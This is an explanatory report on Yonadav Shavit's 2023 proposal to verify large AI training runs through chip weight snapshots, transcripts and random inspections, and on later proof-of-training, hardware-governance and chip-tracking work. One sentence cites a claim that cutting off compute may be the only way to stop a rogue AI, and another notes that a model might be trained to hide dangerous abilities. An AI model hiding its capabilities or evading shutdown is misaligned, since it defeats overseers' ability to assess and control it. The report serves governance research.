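# Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal to verify AI training by monitoring chips: its influence and its critics

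## The 2023 proposal and the limits it stated

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers need to build it. Developers train the largest models for weeks or months on thousands of specialised data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Unlike code or data, these chips are physical objects that someone can count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed using the chips to check whether anyone had broken agreed rules on large training runs. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.

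The proposal starts from the fact that harmful and harmless training look the same from outside. A company training a model to design medicines and one training a model to break into computers can use the same chips in the same kind of building, with only the code and data differing. A government that cannot tell the two apart may end up restricting both, and Shavit saw the October 2022 US export controls on chips for China partly as an example of this. Rival companies and rival states might also accept limits if each could see the other keeping them. Demand for such checks has grown since. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

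Shavit framed the task as a game between a Prover, the party that must show it kept the rules, and a Verifier, the party that checks. The Prover may be a company facing its own government, or a state facing other states. He assumed that the Prover was willing to cheat, but only if it could still appear compliant. He left the choice of rules open, so a Verifier might cap the total FLOP (arithmetic operations) in a training run, forbid training data that contains code for cyberattacks, or limit a model's score on tests of dangerous abilities.

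### From the chip to the inspector

While a large model trains, each chip holds part of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and saves a copy of those weights, called a weight snapshot, to the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that shows whether data has changed without revealing the data. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could load decoy weights just before each copy. The hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the Verifier trusts. To stop owners from installing firmware that logs nothing, the chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed, and makers sign only versions that log the hashes.

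A fragment of weights reveals little by itself, so the Prover also keeps a training transcript, a stored record of the run's settings, its data in order, and intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Training is close to deterministic, so only the true transcript should lead to the snapshot. Checking this by repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and small hardware errors would make the repeat drift from the original. Shavit borrowed a shortcut from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method by Hengrui Jia and colleagues for proving who trained a model. The Verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains only the stretch between them, and accepts if the result is within a small distance of the recorded weights.

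The retraining happens on a sealed set of chips that both parties trust, called a trusted cluster. The Prover first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, runs the checks and reports a pass or a fail. In principle, the Verifier learns whether the training run followed the rules without ever seeing the data, settings or weights.

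Shavit called the protocol he needed a Proof-of-Training-Transcript (PoTT). By his formal definition, it must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁, and run within a time J. It is "F-hard" if forging a transcript with substantially different data or settings that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂ takes at least time F. This is harder to achieve than Proof-of-Learning because the forger ran the training, has the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the training run. Proof-of-Learning guards against outsiders who have only the finished model and the unordered data.

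Shavit offered some partial defences. If every run must start from weights produced by a known random generator, a Prover cannot pass off one long run as many short ones. If the Prover logs a hash of its data and settings before training starts, it commits to them before anyone knows what the snapshots will contain. The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret.

None of this helps if the Prover has chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. Shavit therefore proposed a chip-owner directory that would link each AI chip's identity number to its current owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with small enough features, so monitors could count the chips at the factory and record every later change of owner. The last holder would be responsible for any chips that went missing.

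Finally, inspectors visit randomly chosen chips, or the owner ships those chips to a neutral site. The inspector matches each chip's serial number to the directory, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit would have preferred remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message proving which firmware it is running. He thought it too weak against a determined state, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide from an inspector.

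### How many chips to inspect

One chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose the run, so the Verifier needs only enough random inspections to hit one. Shavit's formula for that number is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

- s is the number of chips the Verifier inspects in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.
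- H is the size of the training run in FLOP.
- a is the FLOP that one chip performs in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

H/(aT) is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing it by C gives their share of the Prover's stock. 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip logged at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying that share by that chance gives the probability that a single inspection finds evidence. The ratio of logarithms is the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance of missing every time to 1 − p, and multiplying by Tm/T spreads those inspections over the run.

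Take a Prover with 100,000 H100s who spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at full use, so the run occupies some 4,030 chips, or 4% of the stock. With 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 3.8% chance of success, and 90% detection takes about 59 of them. That is five a month, or 60 a year. (The caption to Shavit's own table of such cases gives T as 30 days, but its figures follow from T = 365 and Tm = 30. With T = 30 this case would come to about 45 a year.)

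The 90% chance of detection accumulates over the whole year. Any one month's five inspections have only about an 18% chance of finding the run, so a Verifier who wants to stop a violation before it finishes has to inspect more chips or set a lower threshold. Shavit suggested a lower threshold for another reason. If the rules apply only above H, a snapshot from the first H FLOP is not evidence of a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach 2H.

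Small runs are far harder to find, as his figures for two sizes of stockpile show.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

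Shavit also asked whether a Prover could avoid detection by rearranging the work. Training for longer on fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the same chips face more rounds of inspection. Spreading the work over more chips for less time raises that chance. Collusion is a more serious problem, because several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposed treating all the owners in the world as one large Prover, which is practical only for the biggest runs.

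Shavit estimated how many inspectors that global case would need. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching that run with 90% probability would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and Shavit urged companies and governments to practise inspections to get better cost estimates.

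The figure also leaves out most of the work. A Verifier cannot tell whether a fragment of weights came from a large or small training run, so the Prover has to supply a transcript for every sampled chip, and someone has to check it. Shavit expected this work to grow in proportion to the Prover's total compute. He did not estimate the overhead, saying only that Provers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

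### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspection was Shavit's main evidence that a system for verifying AI training can exist. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and in what configuration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 nevertheless gave the IAEA the job of checking which purpose states used them for, and Shavit credited this arrangement with helping to hold the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine while 33 had nuclear power. He also pointed to the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for assurance about American ones.

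Some arms-control methods carry over directly to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a START-like arrangement in which inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, none of which requires new firmware. Working out what the chips were doing is harder, because an inspector can measure how far uranium has been enriched but cannot determine a model's purpose from a fragment of its weights. An article in Lawfare places AI among the more difficult verification problems, citing the scale of the industry, the complexity of the technology and geopolitics.

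AMC Insights (2026) argues that in nuclear and chemical verification, states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections when the suspected state is backed by a great power. It proposes that unusual patterns of computing should trigger inspections automatically. Shavit's random sampling avoids part of this problem because inspectors can examine a Prover's chips without anyone first accusing it, though someone still has to act on what they find.

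### Five premises

Shavit's conclusion, that a Verifier would probably catch a large forbidden run, needs all of the following to be true:

1. The most dangerous models require large training runs on specialised chips.
2. The Verifier knows of every such chip.
3. The chips' logs are truthful.
4. The Verifier can check transcripts without exposing the Prover's secrets.
5. Chip owners and states consent. Shavit called the framework non-coercive because it depends on the Prover's continuing cooperation.

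Shavit acknowledged that researchers disagreed sharply over how long scale would go on mattering, and that developers can often reach a single narrow ability with far less compute. He still expected frontier training to stay expensive, and took the rising spending of AI companies as a sign that insiders agreed. His case that such training needs specialised chips rested on how fast they exchange data. An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second, against 64 for a high-end gaming card. Early experiments had already suggested that large-scale training on gaming cards might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. If that became practical, he thought regulators might have to look for data centres or control the fast network switches that join the chips together.

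The system also cannot cover all AI training, even if it works. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. Developers could train on those chips, or more slowly on ordinary hardware, so runs below a certain size can escape notice. Shavit hoped these older chips would matter less as newer ones overtook them. Some later designers have preferred not to wait for that. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), for example, proposes a system that operators could fit quickly to existing data centres.

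The framework does not cover small-scale training, although Shavit accepted that small models can do serious harm, for instance by guiding terrorists' drones. It also does not cover copies of a forbidden model, which anyone who holds the weights can make undetectably and run on consumer hardware. Shavit considered it ethically unacceptable to monitor personal computers, and he limited the proposal to the creation of models.

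Scientists use the same chips for climate models and other heavy computation, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell such work from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips must be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover has agreed to place under monitoring. This is much weaker than the guarantee in the paper's abstract, that no actor is using large quantities of chips for a forbidden run. Shavit answered that Verifiers could press Provers to enrol a growing share of their chips over time.

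The largest gap in the proposal is that Shavit defined what a PoTT protocol must do but did not supply one. Researchers had already broken the original version of Proof-of-Learning, which addresses an easier problem, and later PoTT research has had to start from there. Committing to the data in advance, as he proposed, also fails when a model learns from data generated during training, as in some reinforcement learning. He described the paper as a set of open problems whose solution would make the system possible, and invited counter-proposals.

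### Parallel work and first readers

Many later proposals resemble Shavit's, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because several people were working on the same ideas at once. Five years earlier, Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had argued that policy writers treated computing power as a mere trigger for progress and missed how it shapes AI's social effects. Two works that Shavit cited as forthcoming came closer to his subject. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how nuclear inspection worked and what it implied for rules on training that needs very large numbers of chips. Shavit took from Baker the suggestion that monitors could watch chip factories much as they watch nuclear fuel production. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial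 Intelligence*, surveyed the wider policy options. In his acknowledgements, Shavit thanked Baker and six of the nineteen authors of that paper.

Because so few people work in this field, this report treats Shavit's influence on a later text as documented only if the text both cites him and uses an identifiable part of his design, such as the snapshots, the transcripts or the sampling. A similar idea without a citation may well have arisen in parallel.

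In an early response in the magazine Asterisk, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity presented Shavit's snapshots as a way to check what chips are doing. The author called his division into chip, data centre and supply chain useful and drew on parts of it, but focused on other questions: who owns the chips, what the owners use them for, and whether the chips are in jurisdictions that enforce the rules. The author also changed the snapshot scheme slightly, so that regulators would compare the snapshots with a plan the developer had registered before training. The author warned that the open research problems, the risk of leaking trade secrets and the cost might make the method unwieldy, and suggested simpler steps for the meantime, such as making data centres report large runs and verify their customers' identities.

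In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Curtis and Wyckoff endorsed the proposal as a possible basis for national or international verification. They loosely described the chip as saving snapshots of the training transcript, but in Shavit's design the chip records weights and the owner keeps the transcript. Most of the weaknesses they listed, such as small models, existing chips and copied weights, also appear in Shavit's own list. They also worried that people might one day train harmful models on chips built for other uses, such as medical devices.

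Other readers commented on the design without building on it. The AI researcher Neel Nanda wrote in April 2023 that it felt like "the best AI governance proposal I can recall seeing". A commenter on the forum post *What would a compute monitoring plan look like?* wondered which regulator could legally run such a scheme. The commenter thought the European Union's AI Act, then in draft, came closest, but did not believe it yet treated compute as a measure of risk.

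Shavit went on to work on policy at OpenAI. His profile for the research training programme MATS, *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, lists his doctoral thesis on verifying claims about large-scale training among his earlier work. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's o3 Sparks AGI Debate* reports that in December 2024 he argued that laws around compute would matter a great deal, since nobody can imprison a rogue AI and cutting off its computing power may be the only way to stop it. That argument concerns shutting systems down, whereas the 2023 paper was about checking how developers had trained them. He does not return to the snapshots or the unsolved protocol in either the profile or the 2024 argument.

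## Proving what a chip was used for

A weight snapshot helps a Verifier only if the chip recorded it accurately and the Prover can show which training run produced it. Since 2023 researchers have made more progress on showing which training run produced a snapshot. Ensuring that the chip recorded it accurately is harder because that depends on who designed the chip, who made it and who has had physical access to it since.

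### What a transcript has to prove

In Shavit's definition of a PoTT, a false transcript counts as a forgery only if its data differ from the true data by at least δ₃ insertions and deletions, or its settings differ by at least a distance δ₄. A Prover who hides fewer than δ₃ data points has not defeated the protocol, even if those points are very important.

Proof-of-Learning settles disputes over who owns a model. The real developer wins by producing a training transcript that someone who had copied the model could not easily fabricate. Under PoTT, however, the Prover already has the real transcript and wants to pass off an altered one. The simplest trick would be to claim that the snapshot shows random starting weights from before any training.

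Both methods rely on retraining short segments. If Wᵢ₊ₖ is the recorded checkpoint at the end of a segment of k steps and W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the Verifier's own result, the Verifier accepts the segment if:

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance ε has to allow for rounding errors, which differ between honest repeats because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. The best value of ε depends on the size of these errors and on k. Setting it too high makes forgery easier, and setting it too low causes honest Provers to be rejected.

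### The first working tests

A few months after Shavit's proposal, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to build part of what the proposal lacked. They narrowed the problem to "Proof-of-Training-Data", in which the Verifier checks whether the Prover has reported the true data but does not check the settings. They assumed that the Verifier could see the data, code and weights and would keep them secret.

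Their first tool stops a Prover from designing a second dataset that leads to the same model. The Prover hashes every item of data, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data produces an unrelated order, so the Prover does not know what the weights will be when each item comes up and cannot craft items that push them in a chosen direction.

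The second tool tests whether the Prover used the claimed data at the claimed time. It exploits the tendency of models to overfit briefly to whatever they have just seen. For an item d and weights W, Choi and colleagues defined memorisation as:

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

Loss measures prediction error, so M is high when the model does better on d than on similar data it never trained on. On average, M peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fades. If a checkpoint lacks this peak, it probably did not come from training on the data the Prover claims.

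The same measure, the jump in memorisation between two checkpoints, can reveal skipped data. Skipped items should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall in the range that contains the lowest tenth of held-out items. If the Prover skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of the segment's items should fall in that range. If only 2% do, the Prover skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

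Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints from the Pythia models, which have up to a billion parameters. In one simulated attack, they joined the start of one run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the model's memory of earlier data disappeared. When they smoothed the jump by blending the two sets of weights, the blended checkpoints lacked the usual memorisation peak.

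Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. Retraining one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments would add another 5.6%. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the whole run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the 10²⁵ FLOP run Shavit used to estimate the number of inspectors.

Secretly added data is the main weakness, because a Verifier cannot test for memorisation of items it has never seen. In the experiments, extra data in a single segment moved the weights unusually far, and retraining that segment exposed the addition. But a Prover who added a modest amount to a few segments would escape detection. The method also cannot detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the developer can later trigger. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the method does not work for reinforcement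 learning.

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) has since dealt with much of the problem of added data. Their software records every update instead of one checkpoint per thousand steps. At each update, it projects the weights onto a fixed set of directions, hashes the result and adds the hash to a signed chain. It then replays a random 1% of updates. If 100 updates were forged, replay alone would miss all of them 37% of the time; if 500 were forged, it would miss them all less than 1% of the time. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system almost always caught added, removed and substituted data when the amount was large enough to matter. For a 2-billion-parameter model split across two chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

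Liu and Sharma wanted to make machine-learning research easier to reproduce, and they cite Choi and colleagues but not Shavit's original proposal. Their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. This assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but it is a weak basis for checking a state.

### Proofs without disclosure

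A zero-knowledge proof would let the Prover keep its transcript private. The Prover generates a mathematical proof that a computation followed stated rules, and the Verifier can check it in seconds without seeing the data or weights. Shavit rejected this approach as too slow for large models, and it is still far too slow to prove every step of a large run. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving a training step with VeriLoRA, a system for low-rank fine-tuning (which adjusts only a small add-on to a model), takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step.

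*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that also proves that the developer used only permitted data and kept to the declared settings. This is close to what a PoTT must do, but only for fine-tuning. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of the computation by not proving the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves how well the model did on it. This proof could be used to enforce a cap on a model's dangerous abilities, one of the rules Shavit had in mind, provided that nobody has trained the model to hide them. It could not be used to enforce a limit on compute or a ban on certain data.

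The published timings come from different hardware and cover different tasks, so they give only a rough comparison.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
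| zkLLMPoT | Main operations of one test of a finished model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

Proving 18,000 fine-tuning steps one after another, at 249 seconds each, would take 52 days. Memory is also a constraint. Xia and colleagues note that proving one such step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

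In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this overhead comes from trying to prove everything. They quote Shavit's assessment of zero-knowledge proofs and dispute it. In their design, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and model architecture before training, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network cables independently hash the messages between servers. The developer then proves only the steps that the auditor picks at random.

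Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, against an earlier published estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one leaves out the cost of generating the proofs. The largest part of the new estimate is the cost of making training exactly repeatable, and that figure comes from tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and they say that frontier developers increasingly rely on both. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

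### From logging to restricting

In Shavit's proposal, chips keep records, and a government imposes any punishment later. Other designers have kept the idea that a chip should produce evidence about its own work, but most have added a way to disable the chip.

In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that chips report on their work from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that its owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip could then attest remotely to how much computation or which data a run used. For the data, CNAS cites the protocol of Choi and colleagues as one possible method, which documents its debt to Shavit's work. Like Shavit, CNAS calls for tracking who owns the chips and inspecting some of them. But it relies mainly on remote attestation, which Shavit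 thought too weak against a determined state. It also adds an operating licence, with a security module that would block any chip whose licence or firmware was out of date.

A RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, also from 2024, focuses on restricting what chips can do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes two of its mechanisms. Under "offline licensing", a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. Under the "fixed set" scheme, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of pre-approved chips, which makes it hard to assemble a large training cluster. Neither mechanism needs snapshots or transcripts, and Ansari does not trace either to Shavit.

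Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design by James Petrie and colleagues, record and restrict what a chip does. A second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and data transfer. It can count FLOP, record hashes of the training data, and help prove that certain work did not take place. It can also enforce licences, which several governments might have to approve jointly. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip.

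FlexHEG replaces occasional snapshots with continuous observation, which would make it much harder for a Prover to hide work. But everyone would have to trust a new device. Ansari warns that the device creates a single point of failure and that nobody has yet published how routing all of a chip's traffic through it would affect performance. Petrie and colleagues recommend building it from open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Shavit had recommended the same two, but they are well known in the industry, so the overlap is poor evidence that he influenced the FlexHEG proposal.

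By 2025, recording how chips were used and restricting their use had become separate options on the same list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes verifiable reports on training, checks on how chips are connected, location verification and offline licensing. The reports serve the same purpose as Shavit's transcripts, but O'Gara and colleagues refer readers to three surveys from 2024, including Petrie's, for fuller lists of mechanisms. They may have taken the idea of reports from that later work or developed it independently.

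Moving from logging to licensing makes faults more serious. If a chip fails to log, other chips from the same run may supply the missing evidence, but if it wrongly rejects its licence, someone's work stops. Anyone who controls the licences can also stop that work deliberately.

### Tampering and disguised work

Every design that relies on the chip faces the same objection, that the chip's owner can attack it in private for as long as they like. Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment, was a mature commercial product, yet Ansari lists a series of attacks that broke it. Nvidia built a similar feature into the H100, but in 2024 Petrie and colleagues noted that it did not yet support work spread over several chips, which includes all large training runs.

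Shavit proposed inspecting chips for tampering, since most physical attacks leave marks. Ansari and CNAS largely agree. Ansari argues that the goal should be tamper-evident chips rather than tamper-proof ones, much as nuclear inspectors try to detect the diversion of material rather than make it impossible. CNAS would start with tamper-evident chips and work towards tamper-proof ones, and estimates that leading firms could build the necessary security in 18 months to four years.

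I find no such answer for a chip that was dishonest from the start.

An inspector checking for signs of tampering will miss a flaw that the chip's maker or its government built in. Shavit acknowledged this risk and suggested open security designs as a partial remedy. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker at the design or manufacturing stage. Tamper evidence is therefore a better defence against a chip's owner than against a state that controls chip production.

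Firmware raises simpler problems too. An owner might run old firmware that logs nothing and update it just before an inspection, so Shavit wanted chips to block old ones and to attest early that they had installed the new version. The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. He suggested logging the program along with the memory, or requiring a trusted server to approve each program before it runs.

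Firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, so Shavit had to exempt some chips. Classifiers can help where the owner cooperates. Ansari cites one that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, instead identifies a property, "compartmentalization", that the everyday running of finished models naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A data centre that proved its work had this property could rule out frontier training without revealing what it was doing.

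### Secrets and shared machines

Companies and states will resist inspections that might expose their models. Shavit therefore proposed giving the Verifier only hashes and checking the real files on a trusted cluster. Software can do part of this checking. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated code that the parties could inspect together. Unlike a human inspector, such code doesn't have to retain or reveal anything beyond the agreed result.

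The parties still have to trust the machine that runs the code. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that rival states never will. It treats a processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had it made domestically. It proposes isolated sites where separately sourced machines repeat the same checks and compare results, instead of one shared cluster.

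Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply a similar idea to the logs. They would tap every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world, leaving the AI chips unchanged. The taps hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data. A passive optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The Verifier later picks hashes at random and asks for the matching data, which go to a secure site for checking. If the Prover has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 such challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it.

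This design keeps Shavit's combination of hashes, stored records and random checks, but Cankaya and colleagues name other work on off-chip verification as their direct basis. It also protects against something different. The taps are there to stop a Prover from getting the results of a forbidden training run out of the building, but the Prover could still carry out the run inside. The Verifier no longer has to trust the chips' firmware, but someone must guard the whole site to make sure it has no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

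### How close these methods are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Proof-of-training fell in the third group, "requires R&D", which covers methods that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. FlexHEG's verification functions got the same rating, while physical inspection was rated currently deployable. Liu and Sharma have since built a working prototype for models of up to 2 billion parameters, so the "requires R&D" rating now looks too pessimistic for developers who cooperate. It still fits the case Shavit cared most about, in which a state controls its own hardware and wants to cheat.

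Governments might also learn much of what they need without special hardware. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and in what arrangement. Ansari reports that Lennart Heim and colleagues judged it "highly feasible" to use such records for oversight, but thought detailed checks through trusted execution environments were not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. Billing records may be enough for a government to enforce a compute limit on its own companies. However, they contain little information about training data and don't cover chips that developers own and run themselves, and a rival state would have little reason to believe them.

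No chipmaker, laboratory or government is known to have deployed weight-snapshot logging. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. Two months later, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical way to verify claims about training yet existed.

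## Knowing where chips are

Smuggling directly tests Shavit's premise that the Verifier knows of every relevant chip, because a training run on unrecorded chips would escape his inspections.

At present the premise is false. Smugglers have taken advanced AI chips into China despite the US export controls of 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are rough, because they extrapolate from schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. But even a much lower figure would be a problem. The year-long run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Shavit's example needs about 4,030 H100s. If the smuggled chips are about as fast as H100s, fewer than 1% of them would be enough.

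*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Some go to universities, and some travel through Southeast Asia. Nvidia long played down this trade, saying that building big data centres on stolen chips was not technically or economically feasible, according to Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025). Chief executive Jensen Huang has since acknowledged for the first time that smugglers took Nvidia chips into China, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Acknowledges Chip Smuggling to China as Lawmakers Press for Probe* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

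Counting chips at the factory, as Shavit proposed, would not identify buyers who use front companies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. A factory count would have recorded those chips under the front companies' names.

### Owner, location and use

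A regulator needs separate evidence of who owns a chip, where it is and what it is computing. Shavit's chip-owner directory covers ownership and his weight snapshots cover use, while most export-control proposals cover location. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage and a* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. The chip might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and a location check would give the same result in both cases. Customers can also use chips over the internet from another country. The US Commerce Department has issued new rules on such remote access, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide.

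Chip ownership is hard to track because chips change hands so often. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a chain that can run from the chip designer through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller to the final customer. Under current US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Under Shavit's proposed directory, the last recorded owner would be responsible for a missing chip. In a similar proposal, CNAS (2025) recommended that the government require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips, and it listed location software as a separate measure.

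Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. They also separate the questions, sorting the methods by whether they check a chip's location, its user or its use. To check use, they propose comparing a customer's stated purpose with its business records, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies give each customer. They rate the first method's effectiveness as low and the second's as medium. Neither method uses weight snapshots or any other record made by the chip.

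### How a ping limits distance

The main technical proposal for checking location is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published in 2024. IAPS advised against relying on GPS, because someone can fake its signals with equipment costing about $200 and the signals often don't reach chips inside data centres. It preferred to time the chip's replies to trusted "landmark" servers at known places:

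1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and replies.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time to get the one-way time, and converts that into a maximum distance.

The conversion uses the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

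D = 200 × T

D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and T is the one-way time in milliseconds. Congestion, indirect routes and the chip's processing time increase T, so the chip may be much closer than D. It can be further away only if the signal travelled over something faster than fibre.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the same city pings it. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in mainland China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away. It might be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection or in southern China, so the regulator has to investigate further.

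Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, faster than light travels in fibre. A regulator worried about radio links could use that figure, which would raise the first limit to 1,200 kilometres and still rule out mainland China. But a stricter test also fails more owners who are telling the truth. IAPS experimented with real ping times and thought that chips close to a landmark might fail the stricter test more than half the time.

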